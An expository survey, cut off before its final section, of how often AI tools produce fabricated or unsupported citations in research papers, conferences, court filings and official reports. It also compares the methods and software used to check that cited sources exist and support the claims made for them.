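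Several findings nonetheless support Zhao and colleagues. The rise appears in all four collections, although the references reached the researchers in different formats. Within arXiv, it is larger in papers and subfields whose wording suggests heavy use of AI. Their method also undercounts invented references, because it accepts real titles listed with invented authors. It also accepts any title that Google Scholar shows several papers citing, including a fabricated one that enough authors have copied.

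Counts of invented references need a baseline, because AI is not the only source of them. *GhostCite* (2026) gives the example of a security paper from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, that cites a 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr", which does not appear in the conference proceedings. Faulty software can also produce phantom references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew an earlier estimate of 17% because the errors had arisen in its own processing of the papers.

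Naddaf and Quill provide a third measurement. The company Grounded AI ran its checker on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and *Nature*'s reporters examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were genuine, and the reporters could not settle the remaining 13. So at least 1.6% of the publications were affected, about seven times Topaz's rate for 2025. The sample covered all subjects, not just biomedicine, but that difference is unlikely to explain a factor of seven, especially as the reporters checked only the top 100. Topaz's figures are therefore a good guide to the trend but not to the level, for which Zhao's are probably closer to the truth.

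If the 1.6% held for all 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them would contain an invalid reference.

### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

Most affected papers contain few fabricated references. In Topaz's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had only one or two. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in arXiv. The share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. They conclude that a few extreme cases cannot explain the increase.

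The conclusion is less secure for SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2 percentage points. If those papers cite about as many works as others do, they alone would account for more than half of SSRN's excess. Topaz also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. One pair of authors were at the centre of 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, which together contained 15 fabricated references.

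Zhao and colleagues then compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and time, allowing for some unmatched references being ordinary errors. Papers with hallucinated references had last authors who had published less before 2023, from 27% less in PubMed Central to 73% less in SSRN. Single authors and small teams had higher rates of hallucinated references than large teams. By 2025, the less experienced authors had largely caught up in output. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI helped them produce more papers, though newcomers' output normally grows faster than that of established researchers.

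The invented works tend to credit well-known researchers. In arXiv papers, the supposed authors were 22% less likely than those of real references to match any researcher's profile. Those who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors credited in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. This fits a model's tendency to fill gaps with surnames common in the field.

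The real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent researchers. If AI tools are responsible, they may be shifting far more credit through real references than through invented ones. But inexperienced authors might cite prominent researchers without help from AI. Zhao and colleagues matched these papers by field, date and length of reference list, but not by author experience.

An invented reference does more harm when a paper's conclusions depend on it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called Topaz's analysis "simplistic" because it counts an inessential reference in an introduction the same as one that supports a conclusion. Topaz agrees that in many of the papers with one or two fabrications, these were probably honest mistakes. In a review article, however, the cited studies are the evidence, so inventing one amounts to inventing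 data.

### What moderators and reviewers catch

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them, though they do not set out to check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv pass moderation.

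Researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' hallucinated references. Peer review and editing therefore rarely remove an invented reference from a paper that a journal accepts. The figure does not show how many papers with invented references journals reject, because rejected papers have no published version to trace.

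By rejecting submissions, journals may keep out many more invented references than they publish. Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, told *Nature* that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published papers. Shockman sells the tool, but an editor has also found many fake references in submissions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, after comparing their bibliographies with published ones. Few reviewers have time to make that comparison, and a glance is not enough. Naddaf and Quill give the example of an invented article on single-session therapy. The person listed as first author has published on that subject, the listed co-authors have written with her, the volume number suits the year, and the identifier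 begins like those of other papers in the journal.

A journal's prestige offers limited protection. Zhao and colleagues ranked the journals in PubMed Central by impact and found that the rate of invented references was clearly lower in the top tenth and clearly higher in the bottom tenth. Among the rest, it varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no consistent pattern. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

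Invented works are also entering the tools people use to check references. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' bibliographies. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that correspond to no real publication.

### Conference papers

Computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences, which review thousands of papers within a few months. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Software extracted the references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv and searched for their titles in databases. The researchers checked the unmatched ones by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they could find no such work, or if a similar work existed but at least two important details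 were wrong. They found hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings, had the highest share of papers with hallucinated references, at 3.7%.

The hand-checking was essential because only 295 of the 2,950 papers the software flagged contained a hallucinated reference. Checkers found one in about one in eighteen of the papers with a single flagged reference, and in 17 of the 28 papers with four.

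The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and its staff confirmed 100 hallucinated references. Ansari (2026) sorted these by hand in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. The references came from 53 papers, each reviewed by three to five experts. Ansari classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four of the references had a working link or identifier that led to an unrelated real paper, which might have satisfied a reviewer who clicked on it. One invented work had already appeared in the first version of somebody else's preprint. Ansari infers that a model learned it from there, though the NeurIPS paper's authors could have copied it themselves.

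In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched the computing education literature and counted a reference as hallucinated only if its details were provably false. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, they confirmed 3 such references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Across all the venues they studied, 17 of the 30 hallucinated references were chimeric, with a real paper's title and at least some invented authors. Neither Topaz nor Zhao would have counted those, because the titles exist.

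| Papers | Year | Share with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central, open access (Topaz and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.2% |
| PubMed Central, open access (Topaz and colleagues) | early 2026 | 0.4% |
| Five large publishers (Naddaf and Quill) | 2025 | 1.6% |
| NeurIPS (Ansari) | 2025 | 1.1% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP (Sakai and colleagues) | 2024 | 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP (Sakai and colleagues) | 2025 | 2.6% |
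| SIGCSE Technical Symposium (Denny and colleagues) | 2026 | 2.3% |

The teams used different definitions and searched with different thoroughness, so the table cannot be used to rank the venues. NeurIPS may look better than the language conferences only because GPTZero applied a stricter standard for counting a reference as invented. Comparisons over time by a single team are more reliable, and all of them show a steep rise in invented references. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also reports hallucinated citations that passed peer review at leading conferences.

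### Court filings

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and judges may rely on those decisions when ruling. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the federal judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in New York for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

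Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has been collecting such cases from around the world since April 2025. He had identified 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October.

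The number is a count of court decisions, not fabricated references. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material hallucinated by AI. An accusation from the other side is normally not enough, although Charlotin includes some unconfirmed cases at his discretion. Each decision counts once, however many references were false. In one English case, a former solicitor cited at least 27 judgments that the regulator could not find.

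The database also covers false quotations and real judgments that do not support the argument they are cited for. An Israeli judge read a filing that appeared to quote one of her own judgments. She had never written the quoted words, and the judgment did not deal with the legal question at issue. Chimeric references also occur in law. A lawyer in Hawaii cited "Greenspan v. Greenspan", a case that does not exist, with volume and page numbers that belong to two other cases.

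Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that those who filed hallucinated material had mostly used chatbots. Professional research tools reduce the risk but do not remove it. In a Florida criminal case, a lawyer used an OpenAI model and AI tools from the legal publisher Westlaw, then filed a motion with 13 false quotations from case law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems with built-in search, though those systems are now old.

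The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, the date of Robert's article. He largely credits better models and tools. The recent figures may still grow, since a decision can take time to reach the database, and a court ruling often comes months after the filing. Lawyers may also have become more careful since courts began to impose fines. Charlotin thinks the total is small, "all things considered", and it is small compared with the number of documents that courts receive. But it includes only the errors that somebody noticed and a judge chose to mention.

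Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common and harder to detect in fields like law, which lack science's databases and layers of review. They may be wrong about detection, because opposing lawyers have much more to gain from looking up every case cited against their client than most readers of a scientific paper have from checking its bibliography. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a 2025 case in Utah, opposing lawyers showed that one of the cited decisions existed only in ChatGPT's output.

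### Official reports and a book

Usually, no opposing lawyer or outside reviewer checks government and consultancy reports. In two well-known cases that Ansari mentions, the US government had to correct its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health because of fabricated references, and the consultancy Deloitte refunded 98,000 Australian dollars over a report with the same fault. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) covered false citations in a publication by another large consultancy. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases that embarrassed governments, including South Africa's.

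These cases came to light because someone happened to check a document, often a prominent one. They are weak evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary reports, which have had no audit like Topaz's or Zhao's.

Human fact-checking does not guarantee that a text is free of errors. Steven Rosenbaum used a human fact-checker for a book he published in 2026, but false quotations remained in it. Quotations take more work to check than references. A search can show within seconds that an article does not exist, but to confirm a quotation, the checker has to find the original speech, interview or page and compare the words.

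## Checking that a cited source exists

A cited work may exist even if a search fails to find it. The work may be a thesis that no database lists, the database may have been down, or the software may have misread the reference. A reliable check therefore takes several steps, and a person makes the final decision.

### Six steps

One of the best-documented procedures comes from the second version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (November 2026), for which H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey checked the references in 50 survey papers about language models. The procedure goes roughly as follows.

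1. Extract the reference and split it into title, authors, year, journal or conference, and identifier. The authors' own source file is the best place to read it from, because text copied out of a PDF often loses its spaces.
2. Look up the identifier. Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. Preprints on arXiv have an arXiv number.
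3. Compare the title registered under that identifier with the cited title, since a working code may belong to a different paper.
4. If the identifier is missing or does not settle the matter, search for the title in open indexes. İlter used Crossref, a large registry of DOIs, and OpenAlex, which also covers works without a Crossref DOI.
5. If doubt remains, compare the cited authors with those in the best-matching record.
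6. Have a person judge whatever is still unresolved, searching publishers' sites and the web where necessary.

İlter's software scored each pair of titles by how few letters would have to change to turn one into the other, and accepted scores of at least 85%. Titles of different papers can score that high. "A Survey of Large Language Models for Medicine" and the same title ending in "Finance", for example, would score close to 90%. İlter therefore also required every longer word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the registered one.

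Identifiers can also mislead. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, displays some codes beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs, but they are unregistered and never resolve. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for teachers who mark computing dissertations, recommends flagging a reference as soon as its DOI fails or its link is dead. This is quick, but it would flag real papers with such codes and web pages that have since disappeared. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of the literature on magnetism, avoids this problem by checking separately whether the identifier resolves and whether the paper exists.

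### "Not found" and "not checked"

İlter's software recorded a reference as "not found" only if every lookup had finished and nothing similar had turned up. If a database rejected a query, the result was "not checked". It put web pages, software and datasets in a separate category because publication databases are not meant to list them.

The distinction between fabricated and unverifiable citations can greatly change a result. In the experiments on rewards and fabricated references, Naboulsi checked 40,840 model-generated citations and classed 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. Many of the questions were about law, and academic indexes do not cover court decisions, so Naboulsi looked for cases in CourtListener, a free database of American court records, and classed any that were missing as unverifiable. Counting every unverifiable citation as fabricated would have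 raised the fabrication rate from 43% to 78%.

Naboulsi notes that leaving a database out of the search can make a real citation look fabricated, but not the reverse. Searching more databases therefore reduces false alarms, as long as the databases contain only real works.

Even a complete search sometimes can't settle whether a cited source exists. *MagTrace* left 41 of 589 citations unscored because the closest title was not clearly the same as the cited one or clearly different from it.

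### How 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026, İlter reported in the first version of the paper that 17.0% of the citations in the same 50 surveys were untraceable, and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. After a reader asked how the figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter rechecked the data and found that the checking software had caused most of the errors.

The software had read the references from PDFs. In one bibliography, the valid DOI 10.1145/3544548.3581340 came just before the word "URL" and a web address, but the PDF text had lost the space between them. The software's pattern for recognising DOIs allowed any run of letters, digits, dots, colons and slashes, so it took the DOI, the word and the address as one identifier. The identifier did not resolve, and the software labelled it a hallucination. Of the 154 citations classed as broken links, 116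 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had lost their endings.

For the second version, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and traced what had happened to each of the 939 citations labeled phantoms in the first version.

| What the 939 "phantoms" were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that the new audit confirmed automatically | 652 |
| Real works with a faulty identifier, web pages and similar items, or references not checked | 42 |
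| References that went to manual review, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| Text matching no reference at all, probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines | 208 |

The first version had also missed all the real fabrications. Its software had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and nine of the thirteen fabricated references İlter eventually found were in those papers.

The source files contained 9,012 scholarly references that İlter could check. Software confirmed 8,645 of them and found that another 41 were real works with a faulty identifier. The remaining 326 went through the author comparison and then to manual review, which found 13 fabrications, or 0.14% of the 9,012 references (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Eleven of the 13 were in two papers.

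The new software would also have done badly without the manual review. Its first pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five of them were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabricated references as partial matches to real works.

The 0.14% rate is probably too low. İlter compared authors only for the 326 doubtful references, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would have counted as confirmed. More than half of the hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues found in computing education were of this kind. The verdicts also lack an independent check, since Claude drafted them, İlter was the only reviewer, and only 46 of the 326 involved a separate search. But even a rate several times higher would be far below 17%.

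### Chimeric references

Nine of İlter's thirteen fabrications were chimeric, mixing parts of real works. One of them looks like this beside the work it resembles:

| | As cited | Real work |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases | Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases… |
| Authors | Schramowski, Ceyda Turan, Nora Andersen | Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen, Rothkopf, Kersting |
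| Journal | *Patterns*, 2022 | *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022 |

The cited DOI begins with the right prefix for *Patterns*, so the reference looks consistent at a glance.

Another chimeric reference gives the correct arXiv number for the Self-Refine paper by Madaan and colleagues, which describes a well-known method for having a model improve its own answers. But the reference's author list is invented, and its title has "with GPT-4" added at the end. A reader who clicks on the number will find a real paper on the right subject and may well not check the title and authors.

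Automatic author comparison caught only two of the nine. For five, the title had changed so much that the search did not find the real work, so there were no authors to compare. The other two each shared enough authors with the real paper to pass as a variant of its title. Comparing authors also produced many false alarms. Of the 67 references with a familiar title and different authors, four were fabricated.

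A person can use clues that these comparisons ignore. In one of İlter's papers, the same two invented co-authors appear on different references, and another reference credits "The AI Guy". Denny and colleagues give an example of a reference with a real title and the right conference, but the authors are all wrong and the page numbers start at 974, where no paper in those proceedings begins. The wrong page number is stronger evidence than a failed search, because the proceedings are complete and anyone can look at them.

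Odd details in a reference can also have innocent causes. One survey credits a *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", although two journalists wrote it. İlter suspects that software mistakenly took the name of the feature's illustrator, Jońca, from the web page, and so did not count the reference as fabricated.

### A test of five free tools

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and judged 33 problematic, a category that includes both fabricated references and real works cited with a wrong DOI, author or publication venue. Recall and the false-positive rate can be calculated from their counts.

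| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Recall | Correct references flagged (of 71) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 28% |

HalRef flagged correct references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were no better than chance on this test. RefChecker flagged nearly all of the problematic references, but also half of the correct ones.

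Nearly a third of the references in the test were problematic, which made the tools' flags look more useful than they would be on ordinary papers. If 0.3% of references are fabricated, close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, then 10,000 references include 30 fabricated ones. RefChecker would flag 29 of those, along with 51% of the other 9,970, or about 5,055. Only one in 175 of the references it flags would be fabricated. Hallucinator does best of the five tools, at one in 150.

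Some of the other flags would point to real mistakes. Besides the 13 fabricated references, İlter found 45 references to real works with a faulty identifier, title or author name. Counting these as well roughly doubles the base rate, to 0.6%. About one RefChecker flag in 80 would then identify a real problem, but an editor would still have to look up half the bibliography.

The test is too small to rank the tools, and 65 of its 104 references came from a single document. Only 71 of the references were correct, so RefChecker's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 62%. Even at 39%, there would be about 135 flags for every fabrication. Badalova and Mayr blame the tools' mistakes on errors in reading PDFs, gaps in the databases and limits on automated queries, among other things, and recommend using the tools only for a first screening.

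### Larger tests and better checkers

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. One part contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes made by altering real ones. The other contains 2,889 real and 467 faulty references collected from manuscripts and scholarly websites. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the real references in the first part, but 1,379 (48%) in the second. GPTZero's checker caught 72% of the fake or faulty references in each part, but its false-positive rate rose from 17% to 47%. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two parts as strongly consistent, which is true of GPTZero's recall but not of either tool's false-positive rate. A low false-positive rate on tidy test data therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on real bibliographies.

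Shi and colleagues investigated the poor results using the chatbots' web versions and found that the chatbots did not reliably search even when told to. Their own system, also called CiteAudit, always searches. It looks in a store of references it has already verified, then on the web, then in scholarly sources, and a language model compares the fields. On the collected references, it had a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The test may overstate its accuracy, because a reference counted as real only if its key fields matched scholarly records, and real works missing from such records are a common cause of false alarms. *CiteCheck* (2026) also found that retrieving candidate papers first and then comparing fields works better than asking a language model with web search. Its system had the most difficulty telling references with small errors from exact ones.

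*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, a checker that labels each reference "real", "hallucinated" or "potential". The third label covers cases that the evidence cannot settle, such as "Kate" for "Katherine" or a page number that no database records. In the paper's synthetic test, CiteTracer labelled 3.3% of the real references "hallucinated" when it read them from bibliography files and 6.8% when it read them from PDFs, with a recall of almost 100% in both cases. It also flagged 796 of 807 references that had led the ICLR 2026 conference to reject submissions, and labelled the other 11 "potential".

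This last result doesn't measure false alarms. All 807 references were faulty, so a program that flagged every reference would have gotten a perfect score. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) has the same limitation, because it tested a checker only on the 100 hallucinated references that GPTZero had confirmed at NeurIPS.

Results also depend on the kind of error in the test. Hallucinator, which had a recall of 88% in Badalova and Mayr's test, caught only 24% of the errors in the bibliography files of Li and colleagues. Many of those errors changed a single detail, such as the year, while Hallucinator classifies references by title and authors. Missing such an error is a failure only if a real paper cited with the wrong year should count as hallucinated. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, show that changing the definition of a hallucinated reference changes which checker ranks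 first, and they point out that conferences have not agreed on a definition.

Kim and colleagues also explain why giving a model access to databases can make it wrongly flag more real references. They tested models on references to computer science papers. From memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the false references and wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones. With access to a reference checker, it caught 99% but wrongly flagged 43%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. If each of three databases lacks its own random tenth of all real papers, a checker that flags any reference missing from at least one of them will wrongly flag 27% of real papers, while one that requires all three to lack it will wrongly flag 0.1%. The second figure would be higher in practice, because a thesis missing from one database is often missing from the others, but requiring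 all three to lack a reference would still produce fewer false flags.

Models working from memory are less reliable on recent papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which came out after its training data ended. For most models, the hardest errors to detect were author lists swapped between papers and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two, both of which also occur in chimeric references.

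In the best system in Kim and colleagues' study, a rule-based program called bibtex-updater settles the clear cases, and a language model with search tools investigates the uncertain ones. The system caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper limit.

The last column below applies each checker's results to a bibliography in which 0.3% of references are fabricated.

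| Checker | Tested by | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags per fabrication found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Shi and colleagues | 78% | 48% | 203 |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% | 175 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | Kim and colleagues | 97% | 48% | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory | Kim and colleagues | 91% | 15% | 57 |
| CiteTracer, reading PDFs | Li and colleagues | almost 100% | 7% | 24 |
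| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| Two-stage checker | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 4% | 13 |
| CiteTracer, reading bibliography files | Li and colleagues | almost 100% | 3% | 12 |

The tests used different references and definitions, so small gaps between rows mean little. The large gaps come almost entirely from differences in the false-positive rate. For a journal editor, 12 flags per fabrication is manageable, because a paper with 50 references would produce about two flags, compared with about 25 at a false-positive rate of 50%. The checkers in the lower rows are accurate enough for choosing which references a person should look up, but not for accusing an author.

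Software that flags a reference only on strong evidence can have a much lower false-positive rate, as Topaz's did in biomedical papers. Its precision was 91%, according to CIDRAP, which means about 360 false alarms among 97 million references, or roughly four per million. Because it required strong evidence, it also missed an unknown number of fabrications.

### Invented and dead web addresses

Chatbots with search often cite web pages, which publication databases do not list. A broken link may be invented, or the page may have disappeared. A Pew Research Center study found that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were gone.

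In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, which has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s, to distinguish dead links from invented ones. They counted a failed link as dead if the archive had a copy of the page and as invented if it didn't. Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% of all links were counted as invented.

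The reasons links failed varied by model. About two-thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, which suggests that the agent had found real pages through an outdated index. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any failed link. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents produce more invented links than ordinary search-augmented models, but they tested only two such agents, and the rate for OpenAI's was 3.5%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current rates may well be lower.

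Because the archive is incomplete, a real page it never saved would count as invented. Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their rates conservative, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors as failures. These two choices bias the rates in opposite directions, so the rates are better read as estimates than as minimums.

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a small program that applies the same test to a link and labels it live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They gave it to three models answering 435 expert questions so that the models could check and replace their own links. The share of failed links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

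These figures leave out the "unknown" links, which made up 10% to 20% of those the models proposed. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links in a real browser and found 11% of them dead. If the final answers contained a similar share of unknown links, the true failure rates would be one to two percentage points higher. The improvement would still be large for GPT-5.1 but modest for Claude. GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, benefited less. It called the program but kept proposing links the program had already rejected, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

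A live link shows only that a page exists at that address. As the next step, Rao and colleagues suggest restricting a model to links it has opened, which would prevent invented addresses.

### Ghost references

Google Scholar has entries for some works that do not exist. It uses "[CITATION]" to mark entries based only on other papers' bibliographies. These entries are useful for old books and other works that are not online, but a fabricated reference can get one too, and every paper that copies the reference adds to its citation count.

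Aaron Tay, the Singapore librarian who tested two academic search tools, describes one such ghost reference in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025). Its listed authors are real researchers who have written on similar topics, and it had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a person may have made the original mistake. Tay is cautious about this because the journals are so poor that even the dates may be wrong.

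Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed, but its source was a journal page that only cited the paper. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as false, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. A wider search can make a fabricated reference look real because the web contains copies of it. Library software can also turn such a reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with a button for ordering the article.

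OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large index, appear not to create entries for references they cannot match, which makes them safer for checking that a source exists. They can still mistakenly link a ghost reference to a real paper with a similar title and credit that paper with the citation. Zhao and colleagues warn that fabricated references will become harder to detect as invented works accumulate in bibliographic databases.

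Good evidence that a cited work exists is the work itself, a publisher's page with an abstract, or the table of contents of the journal issue in which it supposedly appeared. If other articles fill the cited pages of that issue, the reference is wrong, even if many papers repeat it. A "[CITATION]" entry or a high citation count is not evidence that the work exists.

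## Checking that the source supports the claim

A correct reference to a real work may still not support the sentence that cites it. Checking this requires reading the source, which takes far longer than looking up a title, so researchers often use software to do it. Their estimates of how often AI citations fail this check range from 6% to more than 90%, partly because AI systems differ and partly because researchers count failures differently.

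### From a sentence to a verdict

The check has four steps.

1. Pair the sentence with its citation. If a single citation follows a whole paragraph, the checker needs a rule for how much of the paragraph it covers.
2. Fetch the source, in full if possible.
3. Find the passages that bear on the sentence.
4. Decide whether the source supports the sentence, contradicts it or does not settle it.

Suppose an AI model writes "Magnesium helps adults fall asleep 12 minutes faster" and cites a clinical trial. The trial report, invented for illustration, contains this passage:

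> After eight weeks, participants taking magnesium (aged 60 to 75, all with insomnia) fell asleep 12 minutes sooner than before the trial. Those taking a placebo fell asleep 9 minutes sooner. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The source exists, deals with magnesium and sleep, and contains the number 12. It still doesn't support the sentence.

| | AI-written sentence | Source |
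|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults | People aged 60 to 75 with insomnia |
| Number | 12 minutes | 12 minutes with magnesium and 9 with a placebo, a difference of 3 |
| Strength | "Helps" | No statistically significant effect |

A checker that found only the first sentence of the passage might well accept the claim. The right verdict is "not supported" rather than "contradicted", because a trial without a significant result does not prove that magnesium is ineffective.

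Some checkers use finer labels for such cases. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a competition in which systems must sort citations into four categories: direct support, partial overstatement, a source that only shares the claim's topic, and an irrelevant source. The magnesium sentence would be a partial overstatement. Systems must also identify the paragraphs behind each verdict, so a person can review it without reading the whole paper.

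Current models overstate real papers in much the same way. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six frontier systems whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. One question was whether seeing a few of a person's earlier privacy choices helps a model predict what that person will disclose in a chat. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially", but the paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used far more history about each person.

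Zyskind took 40 such questions from newly accepted conference papers. In 43 cases, a system described an earlier paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one important respect, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. The error rate was high partly because Zyskind chose questions that no earlier paper answered. But when the same systems checked the cited papers in a separate step, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions.

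On a larger set of constructed questions, three of the systems rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions (87% recall) and accepted 230 of 245 correct ones (a 6% false-positive rate). A model that overstates a source while writing an answer can therefore often catch the mistake if it checks the source separately.

### Fourteen models and three tests

At the consultancy PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) automated this check in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on questions from two existing benchmarks. A program split the reports into sentences, paired them with their citations and fetched the cited pages. It then tested whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates.

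For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. The share that supported the facts was lower, between 39% and 77%. The table shows seven of these models.

| Model | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
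| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's citations always led to a working page, and nearly always to one on the right subject. Newer models did not always do better than older ones. Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5, but Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open models' citations supported between 24% and 51% of their facts, and these models produced a report with valid citations for at most 40% of the questions.

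Onweller and colleagues suspected that models lose track of which source contains what when they read too many. To test this, they varied the limit on two models' tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 and measured the share of supported facts at each limit.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
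| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Opus 4.6. At every limit, though, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. If the result holds generally, a user who asks for more thorough research gets less reliable citations.

### How the method affects the scores

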